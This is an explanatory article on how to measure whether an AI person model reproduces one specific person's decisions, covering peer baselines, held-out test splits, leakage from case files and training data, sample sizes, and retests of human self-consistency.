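# Measuring how faithfully an AI model reproduces a specific person's behaviour

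## What a model of one person is, and what it is compared with

A person model is an AI system built to answer or decide as one particular person would. Researchers also call such a system a digital twin, a generative agent or a simulation, and the person it should reproduce is the target person. Most person models today rest on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which produces text in reply to a written prompt. Survey researchers hope to try out questions on simulated respondents before they pay for real ones. Companies that employ people to grade AI output want to know how a particular grader would have marked an answer. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) also mention agents that negotiate or work on somebody's behalf in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*.

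A typical answer has little value for that last use. Any capable language model can already give a fair account of how underwriters tend to decide, because its training text contains so much of their writing. An insurer that wants a stand-in for its most experienced underwriter needs more than this, so a test of the stand-in has to distinguish that person's judgment from what is typical of underwriters.

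### Three ways to build a person model

The simplest way to model a specific person is to put background material about them, rather than records of them at work, into the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. Peng and colleagues used each participant's answers to 500 questions on demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, about 128,000 characters in all. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, used much less material. They gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people, about 870 words per person, and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire on their behalf.

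A prompt can give the model examples of a person's past decisions, followed by a new case. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) took decisions from 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 made-up cases of kidney allocation. It put 20 of each person's decisions in the prompt and had the model predict the other 20. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot replies and either choose one or stay neutral. Four examples per annotator worked about as well as eight. Adding the annotator's spoken explanation of each past choice raised average accuracy on judgements of helpfulness from 50.1% to 53.7%, while adding a log of clicks and reading times lowered it slightly. A prompt can also combine examples with background. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) describes one that includes a participant's personal details and up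 to seven messages the participant has already rated.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on the person's record, which needs to be long. *The Judge Variable* (2025) compares models trained on a single judge's rulings with one trained on a pool that includes every judge with fewer than 300 decisions. (Park and colleagues also fine-tuned, but on other participants' answers, which teaches a model how a population responds.) The gain over much simpler methods can be slight. In *Train After You Measure*, Lucca (2026) fine-tuned two small models on between 50 and 587 labels that one person had given to emails, and compared them with logistic regression, a statistical method that here mostly weighs words and letter sequences. With all the labels, the regression sorted 73.3% of test emails into the right type and the fine-tuned models 74.1% and 76.7%, on a test so small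 that each email counted for 0.74 percentage points. The regression did better on the three yes-or-no questions that trigger the email agent's actions, such as whether a message needs a reply. Because only one person labelled the emails, we also can't tell how many of those labels any sensible reader would have given.

### The four parts of a decision

Splitting a decision into parts makes that last difficulty clearer. Suppose a judge and the judge's colleagues all sentence the same four hypothetical defendants. The invented figures below are in months of prison, and each of the judge's sentences is the sum of the four columns before it.

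| Case | Colleagues' average | General severity | Own pattern | Noise that day | Judge's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 12 | +6 | −5 | +1 | 14 |
| Drug sale | 24 | +6 | −6 | −1 | 23 |
| Fraud by a financial adviser | 40 | +6 | +9 | −2 | 53 |
| Armed robbery | 84 | +6 | +2 | +2 | 94 |

The colleagues' average is what most people in the job decide on this case. General severity is how much harsher or more lenient this judge is than the colleagues, averaged over all cases, so it is the same in every row. The judge's own pattern is the stable difference that remains in each case after general severity is removed. This judge is lenient on theft and drug sales and harsh on a dishonest adviser. The pattern adds up to zero across the cases because general severity already includes the judge's average difference from the colleagues. The noise is the part that would change if the same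 judge decided the same case again next month.

A model that has learned only the first column has no information about the judge. Its predictions still correlate with the judge's sentences at 0.99, because every judge gives much longer sentences for armed robbery than for theft. The predictions are off by 6.5 months on average. Adding the judge's severity lowers the average error only to 5.5 months. Also adding the judge's own pattern lowers it to 1.5 months, and the remaining error is noise.

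The vocabulary for the three personal parts comes from research on inconsistency in professional judgement. *Noise*, by Sibony, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, distinguishes level noise (one judge is tougher than another), pattern noise (judges rank the same cases differently) and occasion noise (the same judge differs from day to day). The book calls all three noise because a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. A person model, however, has to reproduce that judge's level and pattern. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the scheme to cancer doctors who outline tumours for radiotherapy, counts occasion noise as a subset of pattern noise, and the two do look alike in a single round of decisions. In the fraud case above, one decision would show only the total deviation of +7, not the +9 and −2 that make it up. Separating them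 requires at least a second decision on the same case.

An average score can make real models look better than they are, as it did with the invented one. Di Cursi and colleagues ran their personality questionnaire a second time without giving the models any text by the person. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, the small model Gemma had an average error of 0.49 points with the person's posts and 0.47 without them. GPT-4's error fell from 0.58 to 0.50 with the posts, but it was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most people in the sample scored high, so a model that tends to predict high scores looks accurate on average even if it is wrong about people who score low. These are old and mostly small models, and stronger ones may use the posts better, but their average scores would be misleading in the same way.

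Psychologists met the problem when they studied how accurately people judge one another. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, an analysis that appeared as a journal article the next year, divided the error in predicting other people's questionnaire answers into four components:

- elevation, whether the predictor uses the same region of the scale as the respondents do;
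- differential elevation, whether the predictor can tell who scores higher overall;
- stereotype accuracy, whether the predictor knows the typical answer to each item;
- differential accuracy, whether the predictor knows how an individual departs from the typical answer once the other three are out of the way.

Later work, such as *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions*, distinguishes normative accuracy (agreement with the average person's characteristics) from distinctive accuracy (agreement with what is unique to the person being judged).

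Cronbach's algebra also explains why models drift towards the average. Squared error is smallest when the standard deviation of the predictions across people equals the true standard deviation multiplied by the correlation between prediction and truth. If judges' severity has a standard deviation of 10 months and a predictor's guesses about it correlate with the truth at 0.4, the guesses should have a standard deviation of 4 months. A predictor with poor information therefore does best by making nearly the same prediction for everyone, and Cronbach cites evidence that people predict a stranger better by describing the typical member of the stranger's group. A model can therefore have a low error without capturing how the individual differs from others.

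### Chance, peers, the generic model and the person's own consistency

A person model's score is meaningful only when compared with other scores on the same cases. One comparison is chance, the score from random guessing, which is often higher than readers expect because it depends on how a study measures accuracy. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as closeness on the answer scale, so a near miss gets most of the credit. Their person models scored 74.8%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

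The peer baseline is the score from always predicting what comparable people, such as colleagues in the same job, usually decide on that case. It corresponds to the first column of the table. If a person model doesn't beat this baseline, its score is no evidence that it captures anything specific to the person. The baseline requires colleagues to have decided the same cases or very similar ones, and often they haven't. *Who Gets the Kidney?* showed each respondent a different random sequence of cases, and used simple statistical models fitted to each respondent's own 20 decisions as the comparison.

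The generic model is the same AI system given no information about the target person. Comparing it with the personalised model shows how much the personal material improved the match, but some of that improvement may not be specific to the person. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had language models score product ideas as individual experts would. With only the scoring rules in the prompt, agreement with the experts was near zero on many criteria. Past scores by other experts usually improved agreement, because they showed the model how people use the scale, and the target expert's own past scores generally improved it further. Only the second improvement is evidence that the model captured something about the individual, but a comparison with the generic model alone would have counted both as personalisation.

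Self-consistency, or test-retest agreement, is how often the target person gives the same answer when given the same case again later. It indicates how much of the person's behaviour is stable enough to predict. In Park and colleagues' survey, the most common answer matched a respondent's own answer 59.3% of the time, and respondents repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The gap of about twenty points is the room a person model has to improve on the most common answer by using what it has learned about the individual.

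For a professional, that interval may be far narrower. A claims officer might decide as most colleagues would on 88 cases in 100 and repeat the same decision on 93, which leaves five points for everything particular to that officer. A person model that scores 86% would be well ahead of a coin toss, and perhaps well ahead of the generic model, but it would still predict the officer's decisions less accurately than what most colleagues would decide.

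### How much of a professional's decision is personal

Colleagues in a profession have sat the same examinations and work under the same rules, and someone usually reviews the cases in which they stray, whereas people answering survey questions about politics or family have no common training in how to reply and no professionally correct answer to give. Rules reduce how much a decision depends on who makes it. Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated that two typical federal judges with comparable caseloads differed by about 17% in average prison sentence before the US Federal Sentencing Guidelines, and by about 11% in the Guidelines' early years. The individual's influence can be smaller still in hospitals. In *Applying an implementation science lens to understand physician-level variation*, which covers 44,371 patients of 204 physicians, the physician accounts for 5.1% of the variation in length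 of stay after adjustment for differences between patients.

Both figures concern general severity or its medical equivalent, and they leave out the individual doctor's or judge's pattern across cases, which can matter a good deal. *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department* found that a clinician at the 25th percentile admitted 36.3% of patients and one at the 75th percentile admitted 48%, but these tendencies carried over weakly from one complaint to another. Clinicians' admission rates for heart problems and for fainting had a correlation of 0.48, while their rates for genitourinary complaints and for fainting had a correlation of 0.09. A model that had learned only that a doctor admits many patients would often be wrong about which patients that doctor admits.

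The personal part is large in some professions. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed 239,521 ratings that biomedical experts had given to published papers. In their fullest model, the experts' general severity explained 11.5% of the variation and their individual weighting of a paper's qualities another 49.5%, while the papers and journals together explained 7%. Some of this probably reflects the setting, because the experts chose which papers to recommend, the scale had only three grades, from good to exceptional, and the expert who rated a paper also assigned the tags that described its qualities. But the weighting effect remained when the analysis included only papers with several raters, and it almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the tags at random. Where experts grade work that is already good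 and no rule fixes the grade, the grade may well depend more on the expert than on the work.

The annotators in He and colleagues' study fall in between. They departed from the majority answer on 20 to 23% of items, so a predictor that always gave the majority answer would have been right on nearly four items in five, helped by the fact that the annotator was one of the three people who formed the majority. The best-supported person model reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness. Departure cases are those on which the target person decides differently from most peers, so the majority answer is wrong on all of them. Averaged over all their versions, He and colleagues' person models gave the annotator's exact answer on about 36% of these cases. He and colleagues take that as a real but modest individual signal, and report that the models' deviations also tended in the annotator's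 direction. The signal is modest because blind guessing among three answers would match the annotator on a third of these cases. The annotators never judged the same items twice, so some of the departures that the models missed may have been noise, which no information about the annotator would have predicted.

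## Choosing test decisions the model has not seen

All these comparisons depend on held-out decisions, which are the target person's decisions that the builders kept from the model and use only to test it. Leaving a decision out of the prompt or the training data often doesn't prevent leakage, where the outcome still reaches the model through another route. That route may be a related case, an interview or the wording of the file.

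### Real decisions and constructed cases

Real decisions from the person's past are the obvious test cases, because they had consequences and a stand-in would have to reproduce decisions like them. But a real case is usually decided by one person, once, so the record provides no peer baseline and no way to check whether the person would decide the same case the same way again. Cases also aren't always assigned at random. *The Judge Variable* describes a study in which Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta compared three asylum judges with high grant rates to three with low ones. Vulnerable claimants, such as minors, appeared disproportionately often before the strict judges. A peer baseline built from the lenient judges' files would therefore confuse differences between the judges with differences between their claimants.

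Constructed cases avoid these problems. The tester can give the same case to the target person and twenty colleagues, repeat it a month later, and be sure that no model has seen it. But the answers have no real consequences, and a one-page description leaves out most of what a file or a hearing contains. A model that predicts hypothetical answers well may not predict real choices as well. Park and colleagues' interviews improved predictions of survey answers but not of decisions in games played for money. Professionals may also refuse to take part. According to *The Judge Variable*, recruiting judges for such an experiment has proved impractical because they tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent. Where both kinds of case are available, the tester should base the main score on real cases and use constructed ones to collect colleagues' answers and repeat answers.

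### Four ways to divide a record

Suppose a claims officer has decided 1,000 insurance claims over five years, and the tester wants to hold back about 200.

A random split draws test decisions from the whole period, so for nearly every test case the model has examples from the same year and the same kind of claim. A good score shows that the model can fill gaps in a record it has mostly seen, but it is weak evidence that the model will predict the person's decisions on next year's claims.

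A split by time gives the model the first four years and tests it on the fifth. This comes closest to actual use, because a stand-in always decides cases that came after those in its record. It also exposes changes in the officer's habits. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, split the records of US Supreme Court justices this way. They built a profile of each justice's legal views from earlier opinions, then tested on the five most recent cases in which the justice wrote for the Court and the five most recent in which the justice wrote the dissent. If the insurer changed its rules in the fifth year, the model may score low because it learned the old rules, even if it learned the officer's habits well.

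A split by case family withholds every claim of one kind, such as storm damage. To do well, the model has to apply what it learned from other claims, such as the officer's strictness about late notification. Park and colleagues used this kind of split with personality questionnaires. When they predicted one trait from a participant's survey answers, they removed all the questions about that trait from the prompt. They also tried withholding a whole module of a social survey instead of the single question. A model can fail on such a split because the person's behaviour in one case family reveals little about their behaviour in another. For example, the emergency clinicians described earlier were only weakly consistent across complaints in how readily they admitted patients, so no model could reliably predict their decisions on a complaint it had never seen them handle.

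The most demanding split is by type of task. Peng and colleagues built models from earlier survey answers and tested them on 19 separate studies, on subjects including privacy, luxury goods and job choice. The models did better on social and personality questions than on political ones, so an average over all tasks would be a poor guide to performance on any one of them.

If the model will stand in for the officer on the same kinds of claim next year, the main score should come from the split by time. The broader conclusion that the model has learned how the officer thinks also requires the other two splits.

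### Linked cases

Decisions often come in related groups, which a random split can divide between the training and test data. *The Judge Variable* covers 18,937 French appeal rulings on where a child should live, from 10,306 disputes between parents, so many of the rulings concern siblings. It withholds a fifth of each judge's rulings for testing and describes no rule for keeping siblings' rulings in the same set. For all 13 judges, the test set is exactly a fifth of the rulings, rounded up, as one would expect if the split drew individual children rather than families. In such a draw, if a test child has one sibling, there is about an 80% chance that the sibling's ruling is in the training data. Judges presumably keep most siblings in the same home, so the sibling's ruling could reveal the test answer.

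The training data for a model of one judge may include the ruling on a test child's brother or sister. The pooled model's training data can't, because it comes from other judges' families. Part of the personal model's lead could therefore come from sibling rulings rather than the judge's habits, which would distort the most important comparison.

The remedy is to draw test decisions in whole groups of related cases. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, split 33,158 claims from 13,253 UK Employment Tribunal judgments, keeping all claims from one judgment on the same side. In other professions, a group may span several case numbers. An underwriter renews the same policy every year, and a single storm can produce dozens of nearly identical claims.

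### Answers already in the background material

Background material can contain the answers to the test. Park and colleagues compared every survey question with every interview question, 54,694 pairs in all, first with a language model and then by hand. They removed 27 of the 177 survey items. Most were near copies of interview questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. Another was the item on astrological signs, which can be worked out from the birthday requested in the interview. The interview-based models scored 72.4% on all 177 items and 69.4% on the 150 that remained.

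Comparing the interview questions with the survey items misses some overlap, because people volunteer answers to questions that nobody asked. For example, one participant mentioned in the interview that they no longer trusted banks, and the survey has an item on confidence in banks. Park and colleagues used a language model to check the transcripts of 200 participants and found that, on average, a transcript still stated the answer to 10.5% of the scored items, and stated or implied the answer to 41.4%. Transcripts stated the answers to 32% of the items about facts of people's lives, but only 2% of those about political attitudes and votes.

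A person model can legitimately infer answers from what the person said, but copying a stated answer is only retrieval and shows little about how the model would handle a new case. It therefore makes sense to report the two separately. On items that the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, the interview-based models still scored 5 points higher than models given only demographic details. The same check applies to an interview with an underwriter. If she explained why she turned down a particular warehouse, that warehouse should not be in the test.

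### Facts recorded after the decision

Court records pose a further problem because researchers often use "prediction" for three different tasks. Medvedeva and McBride separate these tasks, and *The Judge Variable* adopts their distinction. Outcome identification finds the verdict in a text that contains it. Outcome categorisation sorts judgments by result after someone has removed the verdict from the text. Outcome forecasting uses only information available before the decision, and it is the only one of the three that tests what a stand-in would have to do.

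A judgment still contains parts of the decision after the verdict is removed, so it is unsuitable for testing forecasts. A trial judge establishes the facts from the evidence before applying the law to them, and *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out that the facts are usually final only when the judge reaches the judgment. The "facts" section is therefore already part of the decision. Drafting conventions can also reveal the result. France's highest civil court introduces the appellant's argument with one phrase when it rejects an appeal and with a slightly different one when it overturns the ruling below. *The Judge Variable* suggests that conventions like this may explain accuracies of 97% and above in earlier work on that court.

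Watson and colleagues gave their models short summaries of the facts, which a language model had written under instructions to leave out the outcome. At least one of two specialists in employment law nevertheless found a hint of the result in 25.6% of the 1,128 test claims. A simple model trained on three-word phrases reached a macro-F1 of 62.3, a score out of 100 that gives wins, losses and other outcomes equal weight. It scored 56.1 using only the 200 phrases that seemed to give away the result, such as "claimant failed to", and 61.6 when retrained without them. The specialists scored about 51 from the same summaries.

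Watson and colleagues conclude from the last figure that useful information remains after the giveaways are removed, but that may be too strong. A language model picked the 200 phrases, and two legal reviewers agreed with its choices on only 53% and 67% of a sample of 30, so other giveaways may well remain. Some of the 200 phrases also aren't giveaways. For example, "unauthorised deduction from" is part of the name of a type of claim, which both parties know from the start.

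The problem is worse for a person model, because the target person wrote the text. A model trained on one judge's files could learn how that judge describes a hopeless claim, and then beat a generic model without learning how the judge weighs a case.

The sound remedy is to use documents written before the decision. Watson and colleagues cite work on the European Court of Human Rights in which performance fell when researchers did this, though such documents may lack information the court obtained later. As a compromise, *The Judge Variable* reduces each case to a list of features meant to be knowable before the decision, such as what each parent asked for and whether they live near the school. But a language model extracted these features from the rulings, and the list includes whether each parent is fit to raise the child, which is close to what the judge had to decide. An employer is often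 better placed than legal researchers because it can restore the file as it stood just before the decision.

### What the model remembers from its training

The language model underlying a person model may have read about a test case during training. Zheng and colleagues gave ten language models the facts and legal question of Supreme Court cases, with no information about any justice. The models' answers matched the Court's decision in 90.9% of cases, while always choosing the more frequent answer would have matched 57.3%. The justices had disagreed in every case, so the models were probably remembering the outcomes.

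Choosing unseen decisions matters more when the person is well known. For an anonymous survey participant, the training data may contain a published experiment's average result but not the participant's own answer. A memorized average helps the generic model about as much as the person model, so comparing the two removes most of the effect. For a Supreme Court justice or a famous investor, the training data may contain the actual decision the model is asked to predict.

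The safest remedy is to test on decisions made after the model's training data ends, or on unpublished cases. Peng and colleagues included newly designed and unpublished studies because earlier tests of digital twins had used well-known surveys and experiments. When only old cases are available, the test can be designed to reduce the advantage of having seen them. Zheng and colleagues asked about each case twice, once for the justice who wrote the Court's opinion and once for the justice who wrote the dissent. Without a profile of the justice, the two prompts are identical, so the model gives the same answer to both and is right exactly half the time, even if it knows who won the case.

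A model could still recall a vote if it knew who the justice was, so Zheng and colleagues withheld the names. The profiles contain only scores on fourteen questions, such as whether a judge follows the text of a law or its purpose. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model might recognise a justice from these scores and recall the vote, and they suggest further tests with unfamiliar cases and deliberately altered profiles. A simpler check is to show the model the masked material and ask whom it describes. The masking has failed if the model names the right person more often than chance.

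### Cases on which colleagues disagree

Most decisions in a profession reveal little about the person making them, because nearly everyone would decide the same way. If a claims officer agrees with most colleagues on 88 cases in 100, a random test set of 200 would include only about 24 cases where the officer disagrees with them. Nearly all the evidence that a model has learned how this particular officer decides has to come from those cases.

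The tester should choose cases on which the target person's colleagues disagree among themselves, without looking at what the target person decided. If the test includes only cases where that person departed from the majority, and the choice is to pay or to refuse, a model that always contradicts the majority scores 100%. Split votes, second opinions and appeals can help the tester find cases that divide colleagues, and so can a round of constructed cases.

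If disputed cases make up a larger share of the test set than of the job, the model's accuracy on the test can differ from its accuracy on the job. In the invented figures below, colleagues dispute one in ten cases on the job, but half the test cases are disputed.

| | Share of real caseload | Peer baseline | Person model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed cases | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Disputed cases | 10% | 55% | 65% |
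| Plain average over the test set | | 76% | 81% |
| Average weighted by real caseload | | 92.8% | 93.8% |

The person model leads by ten points on disputed cases and by one point on the job as a whole. Both figures are useful, but a buyer who hears only the plain average, 81% with a five-point lead over the peer baseline, will overestimate both the model's error rate in daily work and its advantage over the baseline. Calculating the weighted figure requires some undisputed cases in the test. Without them, the tester can report only accuracy on disputed cases and should label it that way.

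### How many decisions a test needs

For accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent decisions, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 80% accuracy, the margin is 9.9 points with 63 decisions and 5.5 points with 200. Reducing it to 2 points requires about 1,540 decisions. For the same claims officer, 200 decisions give a margin of about 4 points around a score near 90%, which is almost as large as the five-point gap between the peer baseline and self-consistency. Comparing the model and the baseline on each decision reduces the uncertainty, but rarely enough to make a small test conclusive.

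The smallest test sets in *The Judge Variable* have 62 and 63 rulings. For the judge with 63, accuracy ranged from 87.3% to 95.2% across three algorithms and two ways of balancing the training data, a difference of five rulings. The study's highest score comes from this judge. Picking the best of several versions by test score is a form of leakage, because the test answers influence the choice of model. Choosing between versions on a separate set of decisions and using the test set only once avoids this.

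A study with many people but few decisions per person can show that a method works on average, but not that it has worked for one particular person. Park and colleagues can estimate average accuracy over 1,052 participants very precisely, but each participant answered 150 scored items, which leaves a margin of error of about 7 points on any one person's score. Zheng and colleagues' test set has 220 opinions by 14 justices, or about 16 each, so at 80% accuracy the margin for a single justice would be around 20 points.

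The formula also requires independent decisions, and decisions in linked cases aren't independent. If two siblings have nearly the same file and go to the same parent, a model that is right about one will usually be right about the other, so the second ruling adds little information. A common correction divides the number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of decisions in each group and *r* measures how closely the model's successes and failures go together within a group, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The French judge with 63 test rulings decided about two per family. If a tester held back whole families and *r* were 0.5, the 63 rulings would count as 42, with a margin of 12 points. If *r* were 1, meaning the model was always right or always wrong about both siblings, they would count as about 31, with a margin of 14.

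## Measuring how consistently the person decides

A model can mispredict a held-out decision because it has learned the person badly, or because the decision was partly noise. To measure this noise, the tester needs a retest, in which the person decides some of the same cases again.

### Running a retest

Fingerprint examiners compare a latent print, such as one left at a crime scene, with a clean print from a known person and decide whether both came from the same finger. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners. Each examiner received 25 pairs of prints that they had judged about seven months earlier, and used the same software and the same possible answers as before. Nobody told them that they had seen the pairs before.

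A tester can do much the same with a claims officer by mixing old claims into new work, perhaps one in every twenty claims. As with held-out decisions, the file should look as it did just before the first decision. The tester has to change names and policy numbers, or the officer may find the old decision in the company's records. But the tester must not change anything that could affect the decision, for example by moving a claim for frost damage from January to August.

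The person should give both answers under the same conditions. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, repeated 88 questions with 2,058 people and kept each person in the same version of each experiment both times, because a different version could have changed the answer. If the officer made the first decision after a phone call with the claimant and the second from the paper file alone, the missing call will cause some mismatches, and the officer will look less consistent than they are. The tester can avoid this by having the officer decide from the paper file alone both times.

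Self-consistency also depends heavily on the share of hard cases. In Ulery and colleagues' first test, the examiners all agreed on whether to declare a match for 257 of 389 pairs that came from the same finger. In the retest, examiners changed their minds on only 2 of those 257 pairs, but on 44 of the other 132. The repeats therefore need the same share of cases that colleagues disagree on as the model's test set.

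The tester should choose which questions to repeat without looking at the first answers. Surprising decisions are more likely than ordinary ones to contain a lot of noise, so retesting only those would make almost anyone look erratic.

### How long to wait

If the second round comes too soon, the person may remember the first answer and repeat it. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviews 110 experiments on reading medical images, 68 of which were open to this problem. The median gap between readings was 14 days. According to the research it cites, people recognise medical images slightly better than chance after gaps of minutes to a few days, and have no conscious memory of them after 50 days. With ordinary pictures, recognition drops sharply in the first month, but if people still remember a picture at the end of that month, they may still recognise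 it a year later.

Recognising a case is also different from remembering what one decided about it. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, showed 33 radiologists ten chest X-rays each and then, typically 35 hours later, another twelve, six of which were new films of patients from the first round. The radiologists said they remembered half of the returning patients, but also a fifth of the patients they had never seen. They correctly recalled a patient's made-up name or place in the sequence in only 5 of 396 examinations. A tester who wants to ask "have you seen this case before?" therefore needs to include some new cases in the retest, to measure how often the person says yes by mistake. The tester can then check whether the person is more consistent on the repeats they recognise.

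The radiologists in Fink and colleagues' study spent only a minute or two on each X-ray, but an underwriter who spent a week negotiating cover for a chemical plant may recognise the file years later, even with its details disguised. It is better to leave such cases out of the retest than to count a remembered answer as consistency.

A long gap has the opposite problem, because people's views and circumstances change. Park and colleagues waited two weeks because they expected few social attitudes to change in that time. They took their questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that re-interviews its panel members every two years. Park and colleagues' participants were more consistent than the survey's reliability estimates on 108 of 131 questions.

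Studies of professionals usually use longer gaps. In *Interreader and Intrareader Reproducibility of 18F-Flotufolastat Image Interpretation*, specialists reread a random fifth of their prostate cancer scans after at least four weeks. *Bringing light to the reading room* left more than six months between two readings of the same brain scans so that the readers would not recognise them. For short and fairly similar cases, a gap of two or three months seems a sensible compromise.

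### Noise and lasting change

When the person's second answer differs from the first, the cause may be noise or a lasting change in how the person decides. Of these, a model can learn only the lasting change, using newer decisions.

Repeats at several intervals help separate noise from lasting change. Noise lowers agreement by about the same amount after a week as after a year, while lasting change lowers it more as time passes. Ulery and colleagues asked examiners at two intervals whether a print was clear enough to identify somebody. Examiners gave the same answer 92.2% of the time when they saw a print again after a median of seven days, and 89.7% of the time after seven months. About three quarters of the inconsistency at seven months was therefore already present within days. Lasting change may explain the other 2.5 points, but examiners may also have been more consistent after a week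 because they remembered some of the prints.

The direction of the changes is another clue, since noise should change about as many answers from no to yes as from yes to no. In the seven-month retest, examiners upgraded 85 prints to "clear enough" and downgraded 59, so as a group they had become slightly more lenient. One person will usually change too few answers for this check. If a claims officer changes nine decisions in one direction and three in the other, the imbalance could easily be chance.

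A person can also start to weigh the facts differently while approving as many cases as before. The tester can look for this by fitting a simple statistical model to each round of answers and comparing the two models' predictions. *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time* describes a suitable design, in which 33 students rated 50 hypothetical public utility plants and described how they had judged them, then did the same two weeks later. The study measured the stability of the ratings, of predictions from a statistical model of the ratings, and of predictions from the students' descriptions. If someone's ratings change but the statistical model's predictions stay the same, the changes are probably noise. If the predictions change too, the person may have changed strategy, although a model fitted to 50 ratings will vary somewhat by chance.

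A third round can help show whether the person has changed their mind about a particular case. An officer who refuses a claim in January, pays it in June and pays it again in September has probably changed their mind. The tester should also check whether colleagues changed in the same way. If they did, the likely cause is a new rule or a new trend in the profession, which the model has to learn as part of the job. If the person has changed, the repeats should come from around the same time as the held-out decisions, so that the benchmark reflects how the person was deciding then.

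### How consistent professionals are

Some of the largest retests have involved pathologists. In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), 118 pathologists each read a set of 48 skin biopsies twice, at least eight months apart, according to the medical news site Medicine Matters. *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (Jackson, Frederick and colleagues, 2016) did the same with 60 breast biopsies and a gap of at least nine months; *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites its agreement rates. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists twice sorted 65 lung scans into normal and abnormal. The table shows how often the professionals repeated their first answers.

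| Professionals | First answer | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint examiners | Same finger, all pairs | 89% |
| | Same finger, pairs the examiner found easy or medium | 92% |
| | Same finger, pairs the examiner found difficult | 69% |
| Pathologists, skin | Harmless mole | 77% |
| | Invasive melanoma beyond the earliest stage | 83% |
| Pathologists, breast | Invasive cancer | 92% |
| | Cancer cells confined to the milk ducts | 84% |
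| | Abnormal but benign cells | 53% |
| Radiologists, lung | Normal or abnormal | 68% to 83%, depending on the radiologist |

Professionals mostly repeat their answers on clear cases but waver on borderline ones. The skin pathologists, for example, were less consistent on the grades between a harmless mole and an advanced melanoma. A person's average consistency over all cases can therefore be high even if they decide almost at random on cases where colleagues disagree.

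People are no more consistent when the answer is a number. In a blog post on noise in decision-making, Collins cites a study in which pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, and their two ratings correlated at 0.63. In another study he cites, software developers estimated the work for the same project twice. Their two estimates correlated at 0.7 but differed by a median of 71%.

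None of these figures can replace a retest of the target person. Ashton (2000) reviewed retests in medicine and psychology, weather forecasting, personnel management and business. He found that average consistency differed between fields and that studies varied greatly in quality, and he called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

On the 197 prints that divided the examiners in Ulery and colleagues' data, two examiners disagreed 24.8% of the time about whether a print was clear enough. The same examiner gave a different answer on the retest 16.7% of the time. About two thirds of the disagreement between examiners is therefore noise that would remain even if they all had the same lasting habits. At most a third reflects stable differences that a person model could learn.

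The examiners' mistakes show a similar pattern. The retest included 226 pairs of prints from the same finger that an examiner had wrongly judged to come from different fingers. The examiners repeated only 30% of these mistakes, and Ulery and colleagues estimate that another examiner would have made the same mistake 19% of the time. The higher rate for the original examiner suggests a personal element. Most of these mistakes differed from what other examiners decided, so a test of a person model would have counted them as departure cases. But because the examiners didn't repeat most of their mistakes, a person model could miss most of them and still have learned everything there was to learn about the examiner.

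### Why self-consistency is not a ceiling

Many studies adjust for noise by reporting normalised accuracy, which is the model's accuracy divided by the target person's self-consistency. According to Toubia and colleagues, the models in an earlier version of Park and colleagues' work reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. In the current version, models given both interviews and survey answers score 72.8%, against 79.5% for the participants, which gives a normalised accuracy of 91.6%.

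The ratio is flattering because it starts well above zero. Always giving the most common answer in that survey has a normalised accuracy of 75%. For the claims officer who agrees with most colleagues on 88 cases in 100 and repeats 93, the peer baseline alone reaches 95%. (The share of the gap closed avoids this by subtracting the peer baseline first.)

Normalised accuracy can also mislead because the best possible result can be above 100%. Suppose an officer would pay a certain claim on 80% of days and refuse it on 20%. The chance that two separate decisions match, either both paying or both refusing, is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A model that always predicts payment is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 80/68, or 118%.

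The same holds with any number of options. If the person picks option *k* with probability *p*ₖ, expected self-agreement is the sum of all the *p*ₖ². The best predictor always chooses the most likely option, so its accuracy is the largest *p*ₖ. Replacing one factor in each square with the largest *p*ₖ never lowers the sum, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the new sum is the largest *p*ₖ. The best predictor's accuracy is therefore at least as high as the person's expected self-agreement.

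A retest compares two noisy answers, while the model's prediction need not contain any noise. If the officer pays at random on 80% of occasions, a model that copied this behaviour exactly would match the officer only 68% of the time. Real models are much steadier. When Park and colleagues ran their models twice for 200 participants, the models gave the same survey answer about 95% of the time, while the participants repeated 80% of their own answers. A model that beats a person's self-consistency may therefore just be giving the person's usual answer every time, and its higher score doesn't show that it behaves more like the person than the person does.

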